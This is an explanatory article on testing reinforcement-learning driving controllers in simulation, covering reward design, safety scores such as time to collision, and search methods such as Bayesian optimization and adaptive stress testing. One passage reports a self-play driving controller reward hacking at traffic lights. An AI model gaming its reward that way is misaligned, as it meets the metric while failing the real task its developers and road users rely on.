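# Black-Box Verification of Reinforcement-Learning Driving Controllers

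## Learned driving controllers and black-box verification

A driving controller is the part of an automated car that sets the steering, throttle and brake based on what the car observes, such as its own speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Engineers can write a controller as explicit rules, or they can use reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The trained network is a long list of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the car will brake in time. Black-box verification tries to find out without looking inside the network. An algorithm chooses traffic situations, runs the controller through them in simulation and records which ones end in a crash. Researchers use the same methods on aircraft collision-avoidance systems and other machines that combine software with moving hardware.

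### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front, is a convenient small example. In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) trained a network for this task, then retrained it on dangerous scenarios that search algorithms had found. At each time step, the controller receives an *observation* of five numbers: the car's speed, its acceleration, its jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), the gap to the lead car and the difference in the two cars' speeds. It returns an *action*, a single number between −1 and +1. Positive values apply the throttle and negative values apply the brake. The controller does not steer because the simulated road is straight.

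After each action the simulator computes a *reward*, which here depends mainly on the time gap (the distance to the lead car divided by the car's own speed). Between 0.8 and 2.0 seconds, the controller earns points equal to the time gap, so this part of the reward is highest at 2.0 seconds. Outside that range it loses points. The reward also includes a bonus for speed and a deduction for jerk. A collision deducts 10 points and ends the *episode*, which is one simulated drive from its starting conditions to a crash or a time limit. At top speed with a good gap, the controller earns more than 10 points in two time steps, so most of what it loses by crashing is the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

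Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the highest average return,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Dagdanov and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this. PPO runs the current controller for a while and compares each return with what a second network, the critic, had predicted. The difference is the *advantage* of the actions taken. PPO then shifts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and it limits how far one update can move them.

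The formula averages over the scenarios the simulator supplies. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, takes starting positions and goals from a dataset of recorded traffic, which is mostly uneventful.

### Why rare dangers stay undertrained

Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary episode returns 300 points, and that one kind of cut-in occurs once in 100,000 episodes and causes a crash that reduces the return to zero. Learning to survive the cut-in would raise the controller's average return by 0.003 points. Smoother driving that adds 0.1% to the return of every ordinary episode would raise the average by 0.3 points, a hundred times as much. If each update of the weights uses 1,000 episodes, about 99 in 100 updates will also contain no example of the cut-in.

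Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, put this into a theorem about the gradient, the estimated direction in which training should move the weights. They divide the training data into safety-critical events, which make up a share $p$ of the total, and normal events, which on average contribute nothing to the gradient. Normal data then add noise and no information. If individual contributions are also about as large in normal data as in critical data, the variance of the gradient estimate is at least $1/p$ times what it would be with the normal contributions removed. For a one-in-100,000 event that is a factor of 100,000. (Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm; in plain terms it grows in inverse proportion to the probability.)

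Neither assumption holds exactly. Normal driving does teach a cruise controller about spacing and comfort, and Liu and Feng argue that the assumption about size fits best at the start of training, when the weights are still random. They present both assumptions as ways to simplify the theory. Even so, the direction of the effect seems hard to avoid, because every improvement in safety makes dangerous events rarer and so makes the next improvement harder to learn. In the 2022 preprint of the same article, Liu and Feng noted that training needs both crashes and near misses that the car survived, since the gradient depends on successes as well as penalties.

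The same thing happens at very large scale. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that orderly driving between intersections came to dominate their data as training went on. The critic predicted the returns from such driving accurately, so the advantages fell to nearly zero and produced "vanishingly small gradients". They therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples, those with the smallest advantages. This makes better use of the dangerous moments that the simulator produces, but it doesn't help with dangers that never came up.

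### The Intelligent Driver Model

The rule-based controller usually contrasted with learned ones is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a fixed formula for car-following. It starts from full acceleration and subtracts two terms. The first grows as the car nears its desired speed, and the second grows as the gap to the car ahead shrinks relative to a desired gap. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance, a distance proportional to speed, and an extra allowance when the car is closing in on the one ahead.

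Unlike a trained network, the formula lets a reader calculate by hand what the car will do. With the settings that Dagdanov and colleagues used (a 3-metre minimum distance and a 1.5-second headway), a car at 20 m/s behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 33 metres. If the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 68 metres. At an actual gap of 40 metres and a desired speed of 30 m/s, the formula gives braking of about 8.5 m/s², which the study's settings cap at 4. The cap is harmless in this case, because braking at 4 m/s² brings the car down to the lead car's speed after the gap has shrunk by 12.5 metres. The same arithmetic gives the distance at which the cap would cause a crash.

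IDM also controls other cars in simulations. It drives the lead car in the cruise-control study, the surrounding traffic in two widely used benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, and part of the training traffic in *DriveZero* (2026). Its faults can then look like faults of the controller under test. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed their controller's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, they judged that more than half were unavoidable and caused by IDM cars, which for example swerved straight into the controlled car. The developers were judging their own controller's crashes, but their review shows how much a raw crash count depends on the model driving the other cars.

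### Where reinforcement learning is in use

Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 relies on self-play, in which copies of one controller drive all or most of the simulated cars. According to *TerraZero* (2026), self-play is attractive because the traffic improves along with the controller, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used self-play to simulate 1.6 billion km of driving without any human driving data, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In simulation, their controller beat the best specialised systems of the time on three benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

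Other groups have had worse results. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) crashed about once every 30 minutes. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen followed the Apple approach on a map of a real city where they hope to deploy, but fell short of its benchmark results. They traced the gap partly to reward hacking at traffic lights (the controller collected reward in an unintended way) and to the lack of an incentive to stop at stop signs.

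Controllers that succeed in self-play may also be poorly prepared for human traffic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can produce "effective but alien" driving conventions, and add 30 minutes of human demonstrations to counter this. *SPACeR* (2025) lists this divergence from human driving among the main obstacles to real-world use. It is also unclear whether self-play itself improves performance. In *DriveZero*, a controller trained against copies of itself did no better overall than one trained as the only learning car.

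Another line of research applies reinforcement learning to end-to-end models, large networks that turn camera images into a planned path, after they have learned to imitate recorded driving. In *FocusDrive* (2026), the model proposes a group of plans for the same scene, and a scoring rule rates each plan for collision avoidance, road compliance, time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), comfort and progress. Each plan's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. The model therefore learns nothing from a scene in which every plan scores the same, so easy scenes drop out of training here too.

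Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can use very little data. *Poutine* (2025), a model with three billion weights, was trained on 94 hours of driving and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 rated frames. It won Waymo's 2025 challenge for end-to-end driving. *CLEAR* (2026) fine-tunes its model in a running simulator, where the model's decisions affect the situations it encounters next.

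For cars on public roads, the evidence comes from what companies choose to disclose. Waymo runs a commercial service without human drivers, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in which the driving model receives rewards and penalties in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. But Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that it took its cars off US freeways that November after a California ban. Neither Waymo post gives the reward function or the share of dangerous scenarios in training.

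Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so a human remains responsible. Its release notes for version 14.3, which appear in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), list an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage. A fuller copy on a fan site, TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, mentions training on "hard RL examples sourced from the Tesla fleet" to improve behaviour at traffic lights. Reinforcement learning therefore helps shape how cars that people ride in today drive, but these disclosures don't establish how much it contributes or how safe it makes the cars.

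### White box, black box and the word "verification"

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) is the standard overview of the testing methods. A white-box method uses knowledge of a system's internals and, given a mathematical model of the whole system, can find a failure if one exists or prove that none does. A black-box method only needs to run the system and observe the result. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its internals are unknown or too complex to reason about. They include large neural networks, though small ones may be verifiable from their weights.

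Network size is not the only obstacle to proving a controller safe. The cruise controller of Dagdanov and colleagues has only about 4,600 weights, going by its layer sizes, against six million in the Apple controller. But proving that the car never hits the one ahead would require a tractable model of the traffic as well as of the network, because the claim involves both cars and the road.

Corso and colleagues use "verification" in the strict sense of proving that a system meets its requirements. Validation means making sure that the system serves its purpose in the environment where it will operate, which in practice means testing. They deliberately chose "validation" for their title. Many other researchers don't distinguish between the terms, and Dagdanov and colleagues use "verification" for a search through simulated scenarios. In the literature on learned driving controllers, "verification"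 usually means testing, which is weaker than proof. A safety property states that some bad event never happens, so a single simulated crash refutes it. But no finite number of crash-free runs can prove it when speeds and gaps vary continuously, because there are always untested scenarios between the tested ones.

Industry practitioners see this gap. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a large automotive company to propose and rate open questions about testing. Two questions tied for the top score, 4.4 out of 5: how the move to end-to-end models changes testing, and how to argue that the testing of such a model is complete. Only five people gave ratings, so the literature search that followed is perhaps stronger evidence. It found 16 relevant studies on the first question, all about generating critical scenarios, and one on completeness.

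### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide black-box testing into three tasks. In the notation used here, $x$ is a scenario (in their survey, a sequence of disturbances over time), $f(x)$ is the resulting drive, $\psi$ is the set of drives that satisfy the safety property, and $p(x)$ is the probability of the scenario in real traffic.

| Task | What the algorithm looks for | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
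| Falsification | any scenario that ends in a failure | $x$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$ |
| Most-likely-failure analysis | the most probable scenario that ends in a failure | $\arg\max_x p(x)$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$ |
| Failure probability estimation | the chance that a random scenario ends in a failure | $\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$ |

Suppose a cruise controller crashes in just two situations. Once in ten million drives, the lead car stops suddenly from highway speed. Once in 200,000 drives, another car cuts in close and then brakes. A falsification algorithm only has to find a failure, so it may return the sudden stop, even if few drivers ever encounter one. Most-likely-failure analysis should return the cut-in. The failure probability covers both situations and is 5.1 per million drives.

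Unlike falsification, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability require a model of how common each scenario is, so errors in that model affect their results. If close cut-ins are ten times as common as the model assumes, the estimated failure probability could be nearly ten times too low, however many simulations are run. The single most likely failure can also mislead when scenarios vary continuously, because many less likely failures may together account for most of the risk. Corso and colleagues consider a system safe if no failure is found after adequate exploration or if the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. They single out the failure probability for use in acceptance and certification.

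## Scoring the safety of a simulated drive

Falsification, most-likely-failure analysis and failure probability estimation all depend on running a scenario in a simulator and using a formula to calculate a numerical score for how dangerous the resulting drive was.

### From scenario to score

The simulator takes each scenario as a list of numbers. For a cruise controller, three may be enough: the car's starting speed, the lead car's starting speed and the gap between them. The list (30, 20, 40) then means that the car starts at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind a lead car travelling at 20 m/s. These numbers set only the start of the drive, and the lead car then follows the simulator's rule. To test a lead driver who brakes, speeds up and brakes again, the algorithm has to supply a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step. This can describe far more situations, but a 20-second drive with a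 new lead-car acceleration every tenth of a second takes 200 numbers instead of three.

Some of these scenarios are much more common than others. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) describe how common each scenario is with a *base distribution* $P_0$, a probability model of ordinary traffic. They built it to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. A scenario $X$ drawn from such a distribution can include the weather and the behaviour of the other drivers. Norden and colleagues took the drivers' behaviour from a model that earlier work had checked against recorded highway traffic.

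After the run, the test returns a single *safety score* $f(X)$, which is low when the drive was dangerous. A drive counts as a failure if its score falls below a threshold $\gamma$, so the failure probability is

$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X) < \gamma\big).$$

The testing algorithm needs no other output. As Norden and colleagues point out, a manufacturer can therefore let outsiders test its car without revealing how the car makes decisions or even what the numbers in $X$ stand for.

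Scoring a drive only as pass or fail reveals less than a graded score and makes failures much harder to find. If one drive never comes within 30 metres of another car and a second misses one by half a metre, both pass. A graded score shows that the second scenario is the better place to continue the search.

### Distance, time and braking

The simplest score is the minimum distance to any other road user during the drive. Corso and colleagues call it a common choice when the safety property is just to avoid collisions. It ignores speed, though, so a two-metre gap gets the same score in a traffic jam, where it is normal, as on a motorway, where it is dangerous.

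Time to collision (TTC) takes speed into account. For a car travelling at $v$, at a distance $d$ behind a lead car travelling at $v_{\text{lead}}$,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v - v_{\text{lead}}} \quad \text{if } v > v_{\text{lead}},$$

and otherwise TTC is infinite. The measure goes back to Hayward in 1972, according to *HERMES* (2026), and gives the time left before a crash if both cars keep their present path and speed.

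Another option is to ask how hard the car would have to brake. Suppose the lead car holds its speed. The car behind must lose all of its closing speed $\Delta v$ before the gap runs out. Braking at a constant rate $a$ takes $\Delta v / a$ seconds, during which the closing speed averages $\Delta v / 2$, so the gap shrinks by $\Delta v^2 / 2a$. Setting this equal to $d$ gives the required deceleration:

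$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2d}.$$

Traffic engineers call this the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), which *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) traces to Cooper and Ferguson in 1976. Published values need checking because *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026), for example, prints the formula without the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every result.

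The table applies both formulas to four scenarios in which the lead car keeps a constant speed (zero in the third).

| Own speed | Lead car's speed | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 40 m | 4 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 40 m/s | 10 m/s | 40 m | 1.33 s | 11.25 m/s² |
| 40 m/s | 0 m/s | 160 m | 4 s | 5 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 3 m/s | 2 m | 1 s | 1 m/s² |

A car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind a car at 20 m/s, can avoid a crash by braking gently. If the speeds are instead 40 m/s and 10 m/s, and the rear car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², it will crash however its controller uses the pedals. Even with full braking from the first instant, it hits the lead car at a closing speed of 24 m/s. It would have needed a gap of at least 112.5 metres. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) includes the brake threat number, which is the required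 deceleration divided by the maximum available deceleration. Here it is 11.25/4, or about 2.8, and any value of 1 or more means that braking alone can't prevent the crash.

TTC and required deceleration rank the last two rows in opposite order. By TTC, the slow approach with 1 second left is more dangerous, although light braking is enough to avoid a crash. The car heading for a stationary vehicle has 4 seconds left, but with a braking limit of 4 m/s² it is already certain to crash if it can't steer. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at the same TTC, a higher closing speed requires harder braking. *AuthSim* (2025) lists both measures among the traditional objectives for generating dangerous scenarios, and an algorithm that minimises TTC will find different scenarios from one that maximises required deceleration.

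Both formulas give a value at every time step, and the test has to reduce these to one score per run. The usual choice is the worst value, such as the minimum TTC. An alternative is the total time TTC is below some limit. A car that dips to 1.4 seconds for an instant has a worse minimum than one that stays at 1.6 seconds for ten seconds, but the second car may well score worse on time spent below a limit of 2 seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* finds no universally best way to combine the values. There is no settled limit either. A limit of 1.5 seconds is common, but the study of driver-assistance cars that left out the 2 tried limits from 1 to 4 seconds.

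### Rules that involve time

A minimum distance can't express the many driving rules about how long something lasts or what must happen next, but signal temporal logic (STL) can. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the gap is at least 20 metres". These can be combined using *and*, *or* and *not*, and the time operators *always* ($\Box$), *eventually* ($\Diamond$) and *until*.

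Take the rule that whenever the gap falls below 20 metres, the car must restore it within 2 seconds. This amounts to saying that at every moment, the gap is at least 20 metres either now or at some point in the next 2 seconds. Checked at each moment from 0 to 3 seconds, the rule is

$$\Box_{\lbrack 0,3 \rbrack}\, \Diamond_{\lbrack 0,2 \rbrack}\,(d \ge 20).$$

The *robustness* of a drive is the margin by which it satisfies or breaks the rule. For the inequality, the margin is $d - 20$. *Eventually* takes the largest margin in its time window, because one good moment is enough. *Always* takes the smallest, because one bad moment breaks the rule. Here is a short drive with one measurement per second:

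| Time | Gap | Margin ($d - 20$) | Largest margin from now to 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 5 | 5 |
| 1 s | 18 m | −2 | −2 |
| 2 s | 15 m | −5 | 2 |
| 3 s | 17 m | −3 | 4 |
| 4 s | 22 m | 2 | not needed |
| 5 s | 24 m | 4 | not needed |

The smallest value in the last column is −2, so the drive breaks the rule by 2 metres. The gap fell below 20 metres at 1 second and recovered only at 4 seconds. If the rule allowed 3 seconds for recovery, the same drive would pass with a robustness of +2, although its minimum distance would still be 15 metres. Software can do this arithmetic for much longer rules and recordings. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes one such tool, a Python library.

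Robustness can be awkward to use in a search, as Corso and colleagues explain. Because it is built from minimums and maximums, many changes to a drive don't affect it. Raising the gap at 2 seconds from 15 to 16 metres makes the example drive slightly safer, but the score stays at −2. Robustness also depends on the choice of units. If a rule requires both a minimum gap and a minimum TTC, and the drive clears them by 3 metres and 0.5 seconds, the robustness is 0.5, the TTC margin. If the gap is measured in kilometres instead, its margin becomes 0.003, and so does the robustness. Rescaling the quantities helps, but it requires knowing their ranges in advance.

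*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators use STL to check controllers they can't look inside. The regulator writes the rules, records a number of runs and computes the robustness of each run under each rule. The developer then learns how often the controller obeyed each rule and how severe the average and worst violations were, and changes the reward before retraining. Sakano and colleagues tried this on two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, one for the video game *Mario Kart* and one for a small wheeled robot. One racing rule required a car that left the track to return within 60 time steps, and another forbade accelerating in a sharp turn until the turn had levelled out.

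After retraining with larger penalties for leaving the track and for speeding, the share of runs that obeyed the track rule rose from 8% to 99%, and the share that obeyed a speed limit rose from 30% to 83%. Across all six rules in the two settings, the paper's tables give an average rise of 39.5 percentage points. The abstract gives 43.8%, apparently because one caption reports a 27-point rise as 53. But the worst violation of the track rule was just as severe after retraining. Sakano and colleagues warn against comparing robustness values between rules, and they leave open which scenarios a regulator should run. Their racing runs had no other traffic. The method gives regulators a precise way to state what they want, but the results do not yet show that it works for cars on a road.

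### What the scores leave out

TTC is infinite when two cars are travelling at the same speed, however close together they are. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. It stops after 33.3 metres, so the car behind has 43.3 metres in which to stop and must brake at 4.6 m/s². A car limited to 4 m/s² will crash. Yet when the lead car starts braking, TTC is still infinite, and the basic formula for required deceleration gives zero because it treats the lead car's speed as constant. German traffic law, as *SanDRA* (2025) translates it, generally requires drivers to keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead to stop safely "even if that vehicle brakes suddenly". *SanDRA* uses a temporal-logic version of the law to check a car's decisions.

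The usual formula also misses side impacts, because it covers only motion along the lane. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) simulated 30 cut-ins by a lorry with a trailer. An existing two-dimensional TTC, designed for cars, identified 7 of the 15 sideswipes. Their new version, which allows the lorry and trailer to point in different directions, identified 14. Such measures require each vehicle's shape and heading, which are easy to get in a simulator but harder to get on a road.

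Even when accurate, time to collision (TTC) measures only how soon a crash would happen. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, conclude that no single measure is valid everywhere. They separate how close a collision is from how severe it would be, how long the danger lasts and how many people it exposes. A score based on the car ahead also improves when the controller brakes so hard that the car behind runs into it. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that a single score biases the test and suggest using several, although the tester learns more about the manufacturer's system from each extra score.

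A controller can get a perfect safety score by never moving. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore want tests to measure progress as well as safety.

### Crashes that the controller could not avoid

A controller can get a low score, or even crash, without having driven badly. Li and colleagues collected cases in which researchers had reviewed simulated crashes to determine who caused them. Other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 crashes produced by a tool called AV-Fuzzer and 10 of 31 produced by another, DriveFuzz. With randomly chosen starting positions in a public driving benchmark, at least 25 of 104 crashes were not the tested car's fault. Deciding who caused a crash takes judgement, and these shares vary widely, but they are too large to ignore. They are also consistent with the Apple team's view that other cars caused more than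 half of their controller's Waymax collisions.

One remedy is to keep only *avoidable* scenarios, those in which at least one physically possible way of driving would prevent a crash. When a car is following another on a straight road and cannot steer away, the brake threat number determines whether the scenario is avoidable. A cruise controller limited to 4 m/s² cannot avoid a crash in the scenario (40, 10, 40), however much it is retrained.

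The same crash is avoidable if the car can steer into an empty lane alongside. To move 2 metres sideways in the 1.33 seconds before impact, it needs a sideways acceleration of about 2.25 m/s², ignoring the time it takes to begin the turn. That is far less than the 11.25 m/s² that braking would require. A tester therefore has to specify what the car can physically do before calling any crash unavoidable.

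In busier traffic, no simple formula shows whether a collision was avoidable. Testers can run a second, trusted controller through the scenario or have a solver search for a safe path. The collision was avoidable if either succeeds, but a better driver might still have avoided it even if both fail. Li and colleagues warn that filtering scenarios this way can remove hard but fair tests.

Tests can be too easy as well. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a merge at the same constant speed. They collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. With any larger difference, a controller that ignores the other car still passes. A useful test should therefore end in failure if the car keeps its speed. The scenario (30, 20, 40) meets both conditions because doing nothing leads to a crash in 4 seconds and braking at 1.25 m/s² prevents it.

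Even an avoidable crash may not be the controller's fault. If another driver runs a stop sign, a quick controller might brake in time, but Li and colleagues would not count a crash as its failure, because they assume in their tests that others obey the traffic rules. Norden and colleagues consider fault too subjective to base a test on, and weight each failure by how likely it is. Restricting tests to law-abiding traffic makes sense for finding faults that engineers can fix, but it would underestimate how often passengers will be in a crash, since real drivers do run stop signs.

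## Searching for scenarios that cause a crash

Once every run has a safety score, finding a crash means finding a scenario with a low enough score. Each score requires a simulator run, which can take most of a minute in a detailed simulator. Search methods differ mainly in how they use earlier results to choose the next scenario.

### Grid search

Grid search divides the range of each scenario parameter into steps and runs every combination, without using earlier results. Dagdanov and colleagues describe their cruise-control scenarios with four parameters: the two cars' starting speeds, the gap between them and the speed that the lead car then aims for. Ten values of each give 10,000 scenarios.

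That grid is coarse. If the gap ranges from 10 to 120 metres, neighbouring values are about 12 metres apart, and the search will miss a crash that happens only at gaps between 50 and 55 metres. Halving the spacing requires 19 values of each number and about 130,000 ($19^4$) runs. A fifth number, such as how hard the lead car brakes, raises the total to about 2.5 million. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. If a drive is described by 200 lead-car accelerations, allowing only two values for each gives $2^{200}$ possible drives, a number with 61 digits.

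Drawing scenarios at random from the base distribution avoids this growth, but when crashes are rare, nearly all of the runs will be safe.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization reduces the number of simulator runs needed by doing more computation between them. After a few initial runs, it fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical approximation of the simulator that is fast to evaluate. This is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for any untested scenario and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. It assumes that similar scenarios get similar scores, so the standard deviation is small near scenarios that have already been run and large far from them.

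The algorithm then has to choose between scenarios that look dangerous and scenarios it knows little about. One common rule, which Dagdanov and colleagues use, is to pick the scenario with the highest *expected improvement*,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; F^* - y)\right],$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest score so far and $y$ is the surrogate's uncertain prediction for scenario $x$. Suppose the lowest time to collision so far is 2.0 seconds. For one candidate the surrogate predicts 2.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and for another it predicts 3.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected improvement is less than 0.001 seconds for the first and about 0.23 seconds for the second. The algorithm therefore runs the second, even though its predicted score is safer, then updates the surrogate with the result and chooses again.

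In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018), Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each prediction and run the scenario with the lowest result. With a multiple of two, the candidates above get 2.0 and 0 seconds, so the choice is the same.

Ghosh and colleagues focus on safety rules that combine several requirements. The score for such a rule takes minimums and maximums of the separate safety margins, so it has kinks where one margin takes over from another, and a Gaussian process fits kinks badly. They therefore give each requirement its own surrogate and combine the predictions afterwards. On a toy problem with two requirements, this method found the lowest score in all 15 trials, in about 5 steps. A single surrogate needed more than 35 steps and failed in 5 of the trials. On a simulated car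 that had to climb a hill, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the single surrogate found fewer failures than random testing.

### Combining cheap and accurate simulators

Bayesian optimization can also choose which simulator to use. In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) fit one surrogate to two or three simulators of different accuracy. They model the more accurate simulator's score as a multiple of the less accurate simulator's score plus a correction, and estimate both the multiple and the correction from the runs. For each pair of scenario and simulator, the algorithm estimates how much a run would reduce the uncertainty about where the lowest score lies, and divides this by the computation the run requires. It then runs the pair with the highest ratio.

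Shahrooei and colleagues tested driving controllers trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated highway, a merge and a roundabout. With two simulators, about 89% of the highway runs and 87% of the roundabout runs used the cheap one. The cost of finding a genuine failure fell by 26% on the highway and 70% at the roundabout, compared with using only the accurate simulator. (For the merge, the paper gives savings of 2.7% with two simulators and 58% with three, but its discussion of the costs suggests that these figures are the wrong way round.)

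The less accurate simulators also produced crashes that did not happen in the accurate one, so the team had to rerun each failure to confirm it. In the driving tests, the accurate simulator alone found more genuine failures for the same number of runs. The savings may not carry over to industrial simulators. At the roundabout, the simulators differed only in how the other drivers changed lanes, and the savings were calculated from both running time and how similar the simulators' outputs were. Shahrooei and colleagues also doubt that the surrogate will stay accurate as scenarios get more complex, and their highway and merge scenarios were each described by only nine numbers.

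### Adaptive stress testing

A sequence of disturbances can contain hundreds of numbers, and each one changes the situation in which the next takes effect. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses this by training a second learning agent, the adversary, to make the controller fail. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that some failure is almost always possible in traffic, since an oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure.

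Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, brought the method to cars. Their test car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour, controlled by a version of IDM that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a lead vehicle. The adversary has three parts:

- Its *state* is the position and speed of each pedestrian relative to the car. If the simulator hides these, the list of all earlier disturbances can take their place, because replaying the same disturbances recreates the same situation.
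- Its *action* at each time step sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.
- Its *reward* depends on whether there was a crash and how likely the disturbances were.

In its general form, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car crashes} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if time runs out without a crash} \\ \log p(a) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

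where $p(a)$ is the probability of disturbance $a$ in ordinary traffic, $d$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues set these to 10,000 and 1,000. The distance term gives the adversary something to learn from before it has caused its first crash, because a near miss costs less than a wide one.

The reward uses the logarithm of each disturbance's probability so that, if disturbances at different steps are independent, the rewards over a drive add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. For example, ten mildly unusual disturbances, each with a probability of 0.5, total −6.9. Nine ordinary disturbances with a probability of 0.9 and one very unlikely one with a probability of 0.001 total −7.9. If both sequences cause a crash, the adversary gets a higher reward for the first, which is about 2.5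 times as likely. The second earns more if it is the only one that causes a crash, because the penalty for missing a crash is at least 10,000.

In principle, finding the most likely failure gives a useful bound. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that no other failure can then be more likely, but they warn that the adversary can settle on a failure that is only the most likely of its kind, in which case the bound does not hold. The method also needs an accurate model of how other road users behave. In the crossing study, pedestrians on average kept walking at the same speed in the same direction, whatever the car did.

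Koren, Alsaif and colleagues compared an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning with a tree search, which explores branching sequences of disturbances. In all three scenarios, the trained adversary found crashes that were more likely to occur. The researchers also claim it used less than 1% of the simulator steps, but their tree-search figures include a factor of 100 for repeated runs. Even with that factor included, the trained adversary used 43% as many steps as the tree search in one scenario, not less than 1%.

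In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the crash. The third revealed a fault in the controller, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped off the kerb.

Lee and colleagues extended AST to compare a new system with an old one. Their adversary controls simulations of both at once and searches for likely disturbances that make only the new system fail. The same approach could show whether retraining a driving controller has introduced new faults.

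### An adversarial lead car

The crossing study tested a rule-based controller. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) tested two neural networks that follow a lead car on a highway. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, and both had a target time gap of 2 seconds. An adversary drove the lead car and chose its acceleration every 40 milliseconds. Its reward at each step was 1 divided by the time gap in seconds, capped at 100, so smaller gaps earned higher rewards.

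This reward has no likelihood term. Kuutti and colleagues instead kept the lead car's driving plausible by limiting its speed and capping its braking at 6 m/s². They did not alter the follower's sensors, and argued that every crash therefore revealed a weakness in the controller.

They trained the adversary five times for each controller and speed range, with 2,500 five-minute episodes each time. The totals below are calculated from their averages.

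| Lead car's speed range | Crashes, imitation controller | Crashes, reinforcement-learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 2,433 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 3,998 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 1,576 | 6 |
| 12–35 m/s | 3,220 | 10 |

Over 100,000 episodes, the imitation controller crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning controller 16 times. The imitation controller had looked safer in earlier tests, in which engineers designed the lead car's manoeuvres by hand. Neither controller crashed in those 10 hours of driving, and the imitation controller kept the larger minimum gap. Tests with the adversary showed that the imitation controller kept accelerating to close a gap of more than 2 seconds even when the lead car was already braking.

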